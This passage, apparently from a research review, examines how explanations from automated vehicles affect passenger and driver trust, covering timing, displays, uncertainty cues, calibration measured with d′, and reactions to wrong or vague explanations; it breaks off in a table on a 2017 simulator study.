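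Koo and colleagues also report that students felt worst with the full sentence and best with the reason alone, and conclude that the safest message was not the one drivers liked. This finding is less reliable. The published averages support it only if higher numbers mean worse feelings, but the paper defines higher numbers as better. The test statistic also corresponds to a probability of about 0.02 that chance would produce such a difference, but the paper reports less than 0.001.

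"Obstacle ahead" may also have worked more as a warning than as an explanation. A driver who hears it can look for the obstacle and steer around it without caring why the car brakes. The message is useful if there is an obstacle, almost regardless of what the braking system computed.

### Before or after the manoeuvre

In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people, whose average age was 27. Participants sat in a stationary car surrounded by screens. The car simulated Level 4 automation, so they did not have to drive. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. In one drive the car gave no explanations. In another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third it explained each action within a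 second after acting. In the remaining drive it explained what it was about to do and asked for approval.

Participants rated the car's competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability, and their faith in it, on seven-point scales. Trust was significantly higher when the explanation came first than in any of the other drives. The type of drive accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences in how trusting people were overall.

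But explanations did not raise trust overall. When Du and colleagues averaged trust across the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it, the result did not differ significantly from trust in the drive without explanations (p = 0.48). Since the advance explanations did raise trust, the later ones must have added little or nothing. Neither kind significantly changed anxiety or mental workload.

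Asking for approval had mixed results. After all four drives, participants ranked the one where the car asked for approval higher on trust than the silent drive and the one with late explanations. But their ratings right after each drive showed no such advantage, and they judged the car less intelligent when it asked for approval than when it explained and then acted.

Du and colleagues argue that timing can explain why earlier experiments had different results. According to their review, Forster and colleagues found in 2017 that speech before an action improved trust, while Körber and colleagues found in 2018 that an explanation after a request to take over did not, although people felt they understood the system better. The argument is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

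Du and colleagues' own experiment has a similar weakness, because the events differed between drives. A vehicle ahead swerved in the silent drive, and a truck stopped abruptly in the drive with late explanations. The drive with advance explanations had an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic on the route and an approaching police car, none of which sounds as alarming. Sudden hazards may lower trust by themselves. The experiment also had no drive in which the car announced its action in advance without giving a reason, so the benefit may have come from the warning rather than the reason.

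A current driving model also could not usually give seven seconds' notice. An Alpamayo path covers only 6.4 seconds, so the model would have to announce a manoeuvre before planning it. It could do this for a diversion or a distant obstruction, but not for a pedestrian who steps out two seconds ahead.

A passenger may not need a message about every event. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride as passengers in virtual reality while they watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone. In one set of rides, the car played a message as soon as anything happened. In the other, it followed preset rules to play some messages at once, delay some by 20 seconds, and leave some out.

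The selective approach interrupted participants much less, and they found it more appropriate, but their trust did not differ between the two approaches. Leaving out some messages therefore probably doesn't reduce trust much. The comparison can't show whether the remaining messages raised trust, because every participant heard messages in both sets of rides.

### Displays in a moving car

Most of this research uses stationary simulators. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in real vehicles on roads, with a mixed-reality display that overlaid graphics on the passenger's view. One version coloured in the road users and objects that an image-recognition network had detected, such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Another showed a heat map of dangerous areas, which MIT CSAIL, one researcher's laboratory, describes as the output of a network trained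 on recordings of car crashes. The researchers also combined the two, and showed each version either constantly or only when the risk was high.

A display of what the network had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding to mental effort, even though it gave no reason for any manoeuvre. This complicates the conclusion that people need to be given reasons. Perhaps passengers mainly want to know that the car has detected the pedestrian, and can work out for themselves why it slows.

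Other studies have found mixed results for such displays. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews these studies, including one of an earlier augmented-reality display that also coloured in detected objects. That display improved people's awareness of the situation but did not change their trust or mental effort. In another study, showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths made the display more tiring to follow.

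The displays that Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested were probably not connected to the driving. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, describe the group's road-testing platform as a "Wizard-of-Oz" system, which usually means that a hidden person does what the machine appears to do. If the 2023 passengers rode in such a car, a person braked for the pedestrian while a separate network coloured in the pedestrian on the display. The passengers would then have gained trust from an accurate picture of the scene that played no part in the decision to brake.

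### Tone, detail and workload

An explanation can also raise trust without adding information. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people short videos from inside a simulated car. Each person watched three versions of the car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. One version gave only the car's status or decision, another added a neutral reason, and the third gave the same reason with soothing and sympathetic words.

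Message style affected trust (F = 8.21, p < 0.001), and Jin and colleagues report that both kinds of explanation raised it. But style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust ratings. On a five-point scale, perceived risk fell by 0.25 points with the neutral explanation and by 0.34 with the soothing one, a difference that was not significant. People did feel better with the soothing explanation than with the neutral one, by 0.18 points.

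Jin and colleagues analysed each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people. This treats stable differences between people as noise, so it probably made the evidence for an effect of style look weaker than it was. A better analysis might find a more consistent effect, but the change in ratings would be the same size.

Any claim about acceptance should be cautious, because in the same experiment people's intention to use such a car did not change with the style of explanation. Their satisfaction with the explanation did not change either, even though one version gave no reason.

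*Balancing transparency and control* (Peintner, Manger and colleagues, 2025) studied how much detail automated vehicles should give in their explanations. *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* used a video experiment with three driving scenes, and found that people generally had a better experience and more confidence in the system when its explanations were more detailed. However, someone watching a video has nothing else to do and has time to take in a long explanation.

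Workload may explain why people like longer messages in some experiments and dislike them in others. Koo and colleagues attribute drivers' negative feelings about the full sentence to having to take in the car's action and the road situation at once. Du and colleagues' advance messages also combined a reason with an action, but average workload was lowest in that drive, though the difference was not significant. Their participants had seven seconds' notice and no driving to do, while Koo and colleagues' students had one second's notice and were steering. A message that suits a passenger in a driverless taxi could therefore distract a driver supervising a Level 2 car.

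### Explanations that a model generates

Several experiments from 2026 use language models to produce the explanations, but none cleanly tests whether such explanations make people trust a car more. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a model that describes risks in driving scenes. In its study, 25 licensed drivers compared explanations from different models and clearly preferred UniDrive's. This result doesn't show whether the explanations raised trust, because people can prefer one explanation to another when both raise trust or when neither does.

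Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026), in *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, used a vision-language model to adjust a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. In one version, the model chose the display settings directly from the scene. In the other, it labelled the risk first. In an online experiment with 22 people, the version that labelled the risk led to higher trust and perceived safety and lower mental effort. The benefit came from changes to the graphics, so the experiment is weak evidence about written explanations. Both versions used the vision-language model, so the experiment also doesn't show how either compares with having no display.

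The best-controlled evidence comes from outside driving. In the preregistered study *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, 2026), 128 people judged the visual output of five explanation methods, with and without a written explanation of it from a multimodal language model. The written explanations raised perceived trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale and perceived understanding by 0.35. The gains appeared in all seven decision scenarios and were largest for people with the least experience of such visualisations.

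Truss found statistical signs that trust increased partly because understanding did. But people rated their own understanding, and fluent text about a misleading heat map, such as one that only traces the outlines of objects, might also raise those ratings.

### How consistent are the findings?

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology of 59 articles published between 2000 and April 2024, found that explaining the car's reasoning works better than describing its actions. Koo and colleagues found the same. In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues compared several types of explanation with 101 people and also found advantages for those that named a cause. The review recommends explaining before the car acts, but treats the best timing as unsettled.

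The evidence on speech, text and graphics is less clear. The review favours combining them when each adds something distinct, and otherwise recommends visual explanations alone. For *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) ran a virtual-reality experiment with 36 people and found slightly higher trust with spoken explanations than with written ones, but the difference was not significant. Trust was higher among passengers who liked the buttons that let them influence the car. This is weak evidence that the buttons increased trust, because people who enjoy a ride may well approve of everything in it.

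Agreement between these studies would also say nothing about faithfulness, because of where the explanations came from.

| Experiment | What participants experienced | Source of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Stationary simulator, steering themselves | Three fixed phrases written by the researchers |
| Du and colleagues | Stationary simulator, riding | A sentence written in advance for each event |
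| Jin and colleagues | Online videos of 15 to 25 seconds | Scripts checked by specialists in the design of automated vehicles |
| Hamid and colleagues | Virtual reality, riding | Messages recorded in advance |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated rides on three screens | GPT-4, from information about the surroundings and the car's movements |
| Kim, Yeo and colleagues | Actual vehicles on roads | Networks that detected objects and marked hazards |

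In the scripted experiments, the researchers chose the road events, the car's actions and the reasons it gave. The sentences were grounded and consistent with the manoeuvres. But no driving model detected the oversized vehicle or decided to slow down, so the sentence could not reflect or misrepresent a model's decision. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 generated its own text, but it worked from a report of what the car was doing, like the text generators that researchers attached to driving networks in 2018.

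Participants responded to what they could hear and see, so an unfaithful explanation would probably have raised their trust as much as a faithful one.

Higher trust was also the right response in most of these simulations, because the cars drove well. Du and colleagues programmed their car to take unexpected but reasonable actions, and trust ratings averaged 5.64 out of 7 across all four drives. On a real road, the same increase in trust could correct a passenger's needless worry or add to a driver's over-reliance, and we can't tell which from a trust rating alone.

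## Do explanations help people rely on the system only when it is right?

Explanations can raise average trust in an automated vehicle, but a supervising driver is safer only if trust falls when the car is about to make a mistake. To test this, researchers have to observe what people do both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A hypothetical system faces 100 situations and handles 80 correctly. In each situation, a person either leaves the system in control or steps in. The person decides correctly by leaving it in control when it is right or stepping in when it is wrong.

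| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the system when it is right | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Relies on the system when it is wrong | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 5 = 77 |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The manufacturer could truthfully report that explanations raised correct decisions from 70 to 77, but over-reliance also rose, from 10 cases to 15. When a system is usually right, relying on it more raises the number of correct decisions, so even a person who never stepped in or looked at the road would make 80 correct decisions.

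The last row measures whether the person can tell the two kinds of situation apart. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two things from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right cases in which the person relies on the system, and F is the share of wrong cases in which they do. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.9) = 1.28. A d′ of zero would mean that the person relies on the system equally often whether it is right or wrong. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.75) − z(0.5) = 0.67, and with them it is z(0.9) − z(0.75) = 0.61. The explanations made the person more willing to rely on the system but slightly worse at judging when to do so.

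Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the system is right and how bad its errors are. If the system were right only half the time, then with the same shares, explanations would cut correct decisions from 62.5 to 57.5 per 100. Even at 80% reliability, the explanations prevented 12 needless interventions but left 5 more errors uncorrected. They would do more harm than good if an uncorrected error were more than 2.4 times as bad as a needless intervention, which is surely true when the system fails to brake for a pedestrian.

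A study of calibration therefore needs actual system errors, because F cannot be measured without them. The system's reliability must vary, so that the study can test whether trust changes with it, and the study must record what people do as well as what they report. It also needs many errors. With 20 errors, the sampling error of d′ is roughly 0.3, far too large to distinguish 0.67 from 0.61.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

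An experiment with a simulated robot satisfies these conditions better than most driving research. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) analysed the decisions of 140 people who each searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building with a chemical-weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

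Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with one whose faulty camera could miss armed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. It made this error in 16.7% of its decisions. The robot gave its verdict either alone, with its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with what each sensor had found.

Both kinds of explanation reported quantities that the robot used to decide. It combined its sensor readings into a probability of danger, weighed possible injury against lost time, and chose the better declaration. Software then put the probability or the readings into a sentence template. A VLA's free-text reasoning has no such guaranteed link to its path.

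The table gives the results for the faulty robot, except for one row on the perfect robot. The last three rows are estimates calculated from the published averages.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot's advice | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the faulty robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
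| Trust in the perfect robot's ability (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Estimated reliance when the robot was right | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Estimated reliance when the robot was wrong | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Estimated d′ | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

If A is the share of advice that people followed, C the share of correct decisions and w the share of wrong advice, then over-reliance is

F = ½ + (A − C) / 2w

For the verdict alone, F = 0.5 + 0.023/0.334 ≈ 0.57. The estimates are rough because they use group averages, and people who restarted a mission may have seen the same error twice. But whatever the error rate, if people decided correctly more often than they followed the advice, they must have rejected more than half of the wrong advice. This happened with both kinds of explanation but not with the verdict alone.

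Unlike the explanations in the invented example, these led people to rely on the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The overall rate at which people followed its advice did not change significantly, so a study that recorded only this rate would have missed the improvement.

The trust questionnaire would have been even more misleading. When the robot gave only its verdict, people trusted the faulty robot about two points less than the perfect one. With confidence statements, the gap was 0.03 points, which could be read as showing that the explanations had made people unable to tell a good robot from a bad one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. This seems reasonable, since a robot that gives good warning of its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Trust in a system as a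 whole is therefore a poor substitute for observing how people respond to each piece of advice.

The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. Someone who heard that the camera had found nothing but the microphone had picked up hostile talk could infer that the camera might be at fault. A confidence figure gives no such clue, yet people who heard only the figure also reported understanding how the robot made its decisions.

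The faulty robot's other sensors still worked, so when its camera missed a gunman, the conflicting readings lowered its stated confidence. Its confidence therefore tended to be lower when its verdict was wrong, which made it well suited to explaining its verdicts. The perfect robot made no errors, and people followed 87.8% of its advice when it stated its confidence, compared with 93.4% when it gave only a verdict. That difference was not significant, but stating doubt could plausibly lead people to reject good advice.

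### Displays of the car's uncertainty

Drivers have less time than the robot's teammates, and most experiments on calibration in cars use a simple signal instead of sentences. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe two examples from 2013 in *Automation Transparency*. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed an uncertain-looking face in unclear situations, which left drivers with more time before a possible collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how uncertain the car was. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster when they had to. Well-calibrated drivers should behave like this, attending to other things while the car is dependable and being ready to take over when it is not.

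Kunze and colleagues then tested a heartbeat as the signal. In their simulator, 34 people rode along a motorway for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. Fog varied the visibility across four levels, from about 1,000 metres down to 91. Half of them had a display with an animated heart, which beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 in the thickest fog. At several points, the experimenter asked everyone to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely.

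Among people with the display, each step towards clearer air raised trust by about 16 percentage points. Among those without it, trust rose by less than one point per step, which could easily be chance. Both groups could see the fog, but people seem to have needed the display to realise that fog made the car less dependable.

Near the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car asked the driver to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle. Researchers often judge such takeovers by the minimum time to collision, the shortest time left before impact at the current speeds. It averaged 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, although they did not react significantly faster. They had already shifted more of their attention from the tablet to the road, which probably explains their advantage. In a surprise test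 midway through the drive, they also answered 68% of questions about the traffic correctly, compared with 49% in the other group.

This is good evidence that a display can direct attention to the road in time, but weaker evidence of calibration. The researchers tied the heartbeat to the fog, but until the takeover the car drove without fault in both fog and clear air, so people who kept trusting it in the earlier fog were not making a mistake. Both groups also received an alarm at the critical moment, so nobody had to judge whether to step in. The experiment can't provide a d′ because it had only one failure and no situations that tempted people to intervene needlessly.

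People also rated their effort higher with the display (5.5 out of 7) than without it (3.7), and they spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at it. They solved fewer search tasks with the display than without it, even when the heart was beating slowly. A driver who has to keep checking a display loses some of the benefit of automation, and may stop checking after weeks without a problem.

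Giving drivers more detail may not solve this problem. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (2019), by the same researchers, tested a display that showed separate uncertainties for different functions of the car. Less experienced drivers benefited most during takeovers, but interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major obstacle.

### Trust after errors

People also adjust their trust when they see a car fail. In simulators, trust tends to grow during uneventful driving, dip after a malfunction, and recover quickly if the car then drives well. The dip seems to be smaller or absent when drivers have learned beforehand what can cause a malfunction and practised handling one.

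The absence of a dip in trust is hard to interpret. Informed drivers may have already allowed for the malfunction, which would be good calibration. If so, they should have trusted the system less than other drivers did before anything went wrong. The experimental evidence, from groups of about a dozen people, shows no clear difference. The information may instead have made the failure seem excusable. A record of when people intervened could distinguish these possibilities, which trust ratings can't.

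Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, ran an experiment with many more errors but no explanations. Sixty people each took six simulated drives, with 15 events per drive. The car responded correctly to 93%, 80% or 60% of the events, making one, three or six errors per drive. In some drives it failed to warn of an obstacle, and in others it asked the driver to take over when the road was clear. Half the drivers also had a search task on a tablet.

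When reliability was low, missed obstacles damaged trust more than false alarms did. Drivers were also 0.41 seconds slower in the next takeover after a missed obstacle, while false alarms had no significant effect. This fits poorly with the idea that lower trust makes people more vigilant, since drivers reacted more slowly after the error that hurt trust more.

Drivers busy with the tablet were slower to take over on the rare occasions when the most reliable car failed to warn them of an obstacle. At 93% reliability, they took over after 4.5 seconds when the car warned them and after 6.1 seconds when it didn't. At 70 kilometres per hour, that difference is about 30 metres of road. Averaged over all conditions, the difference was only 0.65 seconds.

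An explanation could be most valuable when the car has missed an obstacle, if something in it alerted the driver. Chen and Liu's design would suit a test of this. Each driver met 20 errors in 90 events, so 60 drivers provide 1,200 errors, enough to estimate how often a group relies on the car when it is wrong. Researchers would need to add explanations to some of the drives and record every intervention, including unnecessary ones.

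### Agreeing with a car that is wrong

In the invented example, a person relies more on a system whether or not it is right. *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers some evidence that explanations of a car's behaviour can have this effect. Thirty-four people watched eight clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving. In four clips the car made a mistake, such as turning into the wrong road or overtaking into oncoming traffic. Some clips included a map of the surroundings and the car's current manoeuvre, while others added text and speech explaining the manoeuvre.

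Participants rated whether the car had behaved appropriately, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For the wrong manoeuvres, the average rating was −0.14 without explanations and 0.56 with them. The study did not test this difference separately, but across all eight clips, explanations significantly raised the average from 1.06 to 1.64 (p = 0.04). Average agreement was higher for both good and bad driving, as the invented example would predict.

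The size of the effect is uncertain because the published averages are inconsistent. If each version had as many wrong manoeuvres as acceptable ones, the acceptable ones would have needed an average rating of 2.26 without explanations and 2.72 with them, but the scale ends at 2. An average reported for another question, −2.06, is also outside the scale. The cause may be a simple error in coding or reporting the ratings, but until it is corrected, the study can serve as a warning but can't reliably show how large the effect is.

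The participants also could not intervene. Across all clips, the explanations slightly reduced how much they felt the need to, but not significantly. They were responding to videos, and a person in a moving car might feel quite differently about oncoming traffic.

The same people were similarly ready to agree in another part of the study, where they said whether they believed each of 24 statements about automated driving, half of them false. They believed 40% of the short statements and 71% of those that included an account of how something works. One false statement with such an account was that animal rights activists campaign against ultrasonic sensors because they disorient bats. The two groups contained different statements, so some may just have sounded more likely. Still, a little technical detail may be enough to make a claim seem true, which is a problem if explanations are supposed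 to help drivers notice errors.

### Reasons, confidence and detected objects

There is stronger evidence that displays of uncertainty calibrate drivers' trust than that stated reasons do. In the heartbeat experiment, trust changed with the displayed uncertainty and takeovers were safer. The two earlier experiments also found better takeovers or larger safety margins. The experiments on stated reasons mostly measured average trust in cars that made no mistakes. But none of the driving experiments compared the two approaches directly, so the evidence for stated reasons may be weaker only because they have had fewer fair tests.

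Outside driving, by contrast, Tatasciore (2024) found that making an automated decision aid more transparent helped people use its advice more accurately, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their perceived workload. The study also varied whether the aid gave its confidence. Confidence information had no overall benefit, although people did use it. When confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the right advice.

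Low confidence reduced both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) used to compute d′. People became more cautious, which improves decisions only if low-confidence advice is wrong much more often than other advice. In the robot experiment, the faulty camera linked low confidence to errors by making the sensors disagree. A confidence figure with a weaker link to errors would make people hesitate when the advice was right.

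A display of detected objects can reveal errors that the car has not detected. If a pedestrian is on the crossing but missing from the display, a driver has a reason to brake, even if the car's confidence is high. Showing the robot's sensor findings is the closest equivalent that has been tested, and it improved decisions about as much as showing its confidence did. There is less evidence from driving. In the road test by Kim, Yeo and colleagues, such a display raised trust, but that doesn't show that passengers would notice a missing object.

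Researchers have also added uncertainty to such displays. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) studied graphics showing where the car predicts other road users will go and how sure it is. They were interested in trust, situation awareness and mental load. A test of calibration would also have to include wrong predictions and record whether people intervened.

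Simple graphics can show detected objects and uncertainty, while a sentence takes time to hear or read. Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found in a simulator study that 39 drivers preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards. It might be sensible to show a supervising driver a graphic during the manoeuvre and give the reasons afterwards, although the reasons would then come too late to expose an error in time.

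A display of uncertainty also works only if the car can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Kunze and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the heartbeat on the simulated visibility. Current driving models may not provide a usable estimate. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1's confidence in its text hardly changed when its images were corrupted, so a heartbeat based on that confidence would have kept showing low uncertainty in the fog.

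## What happens when the explanation is wrong?

If a car brakes for a pedestrian but announces that a cyclist is crossing, anyone watching the road can tell that the explanation is wrong. Current driving models sometimes describe things that aren't there, so passengers will hear such mistakes if cars read their reasoning aloud. Three research groups have tested how people react to false explanations in driving simulations. People often lost confidence in cars that drove well, but many did nothing when a car's announcement implied that it had missed some nearby traffic.

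### The same drive with different explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving constant and varied only the explanation. In an online experiment, 232 people each watched nine simulated scenes of 10 to 30 seconds, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or another driver running a red light. They saw each scene three times, once with a correct explanation, once with only the reason wrong, and once with both the action and the reason wrong. A synthetic voice spoke the explanation while the dashboard displayed it. People rated the car after each of the 27 videos.

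| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather take control | 63.5% | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
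| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the columns were significant. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. On that basis, a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 0.6 standard deviations, and a wrong action and reason together lowered it by about 0.9. Comfort fell by about 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations respectively, and satisfaction by about 1.3 and 1.6.

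Kaufman and colleagues advise developers to get the description of the action right before the reason. The experiment only weakly supports this advice, because no version combined a wrong action with a correct reason. The ratings in the last column may be lowest because those explanations contained two mistakes. But people seemed to consider what would happen if the car did what it announced. Their confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash than when that action would have been harmless.

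The experiment also had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Every participant saw the same drive with three different explanations, which made the mistakes easier to spot than they would be on a single ride.

People also rated each scene's risk of harm and driving difficulty. Each extra point of perceived harm lowered comfort by 0.43 points and the share who would rely on the car by about 7 percentage points. Each extra point of difficulty raised that share by 6 percentage points, perhaps because people doubted they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes that seemed more harmful, but more in scenes that seemed more difficult. These opposite effects may not be reliable, because harm and difficulty were correlated (r = 0.69) across only 24 analysed scenes, which makes their effects hard to separate.

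People who already trusted automated vehicles more gave higher ratings for comfort and for confidence in the driving (correlations of 0.52 and 0.51). So did people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about such vehicles (0.38 and 0.36). These correlations use each person's average rating over all the videos, so they don't show whether trusting or knowledgeable people are more forgiving of mistakes. General trust in automated vehicles did not fall over the session, although people felt afterwards that they understood such vehicles' decisions less well.

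### Is it unfair to mark the car down?

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving even when the driving was identical. This drop in trust may be reasonable rather than a failure of calibration, because a short video is little evidence of how a car will drive elsewhere, and a wrong explanation may reveal a fault in the car's perception that has not yet caused trouble.

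Suppose a passenger believes that one car in ten has poor perception. Cars with poor perception give a wrong explanation in 30% of scenes, and other cars do so in 5%. After one wrong explanation, the probability that this car has poor perception is

(0.1 · 0.3) / (0.1 · 0.3 + 0.9 · 0.05) = 0.4

The passenger should now be four times as worried. But if the mistakes come from a separate text generator that is equally unreliable in every car, the probability should stay at 10%. So whether the passenger is right to lose confidence depends on how the car produces its explanations, which passengers rarely know.

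A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that a wrong label can matter. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, an Uber test vehicle detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the same direction as the car, in the next lane. If the car had announced "bicycle ahead", an attentive operator would have had good reason to brake.

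Studies of language models also suggest that distrust of a poor explanation can help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that when people found a model's reasoning trace unhelpful, they were less likely to believe its answer, and most of those answers were wrong. The link between the quality of the explanation and the quality of the output seems weaker for driving models. In the tests of Alpamayo-R1 with noise and fog, a change in the text was a good sign that the planned path had changed, but a poor sign that it had become worse.

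People in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues could have learned that the explanations were a poor guide to the driving, because two-thirds of the explanations were wrong yet the car drove well in nearly every video. Anyone who learned this would have penalised wrong explanations less as the session went on. The published analysis doesn't account for the order of the videos, so it can't show whether anyone did. A better test would compare a car whose wrong explanations tend to come before bad driving with one whose wrong explanations are harmless, and measure whether people learn the difference.

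### Vague explanations that hide mistakes

A developer could avoid visible mistakes by making explanations too vague to be wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this at Oxford with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four to five minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car called every pedestrian a "road user", every car or bicycle a "vehicle", and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two, its explanations were specific, but the researchers had added mistakes. One ride had one mistake in 22 explanations, when the car called another car a van. The other had 12 mistakes in 24, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or reporting that a green light was off. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

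| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were more anxious on the ride with many mistakes than on the rides with one mistake or vague explanations. They also felt less safe with many mistakes than with one. They felt almost as safe with vague explanations as with one mistake, but the difference between vague explanations and many mistakes was not significant. They wanted to take over significantly more with many mistakes than with vague explanations, but the difference between many mistakes and one was not significant.

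Omeiza and colleagues expected passengers to feel safest with vague explanations, but the results don't support this. In the abstract of a preprint of the paper, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) wrote that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. The ratings of 4.89 and 4.93 don't support that either, and the published abstract leaves the claim out.

Each kind of explanation was also tested on a different route, so the roads may account for some of the differences. Five passengers commented on aggressive driving on the ride with many mistakes in the explanations, compared with one on the ride with vague explanations. The route may have been rougher, or the mistakes may have made ordinary driving seem worse, as they did in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

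Passengers could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The ride with many mistakes had 11 more wrong explanations than the ride with one mistake, but only 3.26 more presses. Most of the mistakes must therefore have gone unnoticed or seemed too minor to report.

Omeiza and colleagues use the term "transparency paradox" to mean that details which help engineers and remote operators may only worry passengers. A vague explanation avoids this worry by hiding evidence of mistakes. "Road user crossing" is the same explanation whether the car has recognised a pedestrian or mistaken one for a cyclist, so passengers would feel equally safe with a system that made one mistake or twelve. One passenger even saw vagueness as a sign of competence, writing that with general words "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings".

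How much a wrong explanation matters depends on what the listener can do. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't brake, so hiding a minor mix-up between a car and a van may spare them some anxiety and do little harm. A remote operator or a driver supervising a Level 2 car needs to know that the car can't distinguish a green light from a broken one. Engineers could log detailed explanations while passengers heard simpler ones, but those passengers would then have less reason to end the ride early or choose another car next time.

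Six people found the vague explanations unintelligible and five complained that they were vague, but nobody made either complaint about the specific ones.

### False traffic reports

Unlike these two experiments, a 2017 simulator study at the University of Southern Denmark let people take control. In *Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?*, Andersen, Köslich and colleagues told 73 people, mostly students with experience in programming or robotics, that they could take over from a self-driving car at any time by braking. The drive lasted just under two minutes. The car crossed a junction, met a pedestrian and then reached a second junction, where it was designed to coordinate with five other self-driving cars and pass between them without slowing down.

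The car was silent for one group. For the others, it continuously explained what it was doing and why, and at the second junction it announced how many self-driving cars it had detected. The correct number was five, but some people heard two and others heard zero. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Announcement at the second junction | People | Braked | Noticed the false number | Noticed it but didn't brake |
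|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | – | – |
| Five cars (correct) | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Two cars (false) | 16 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
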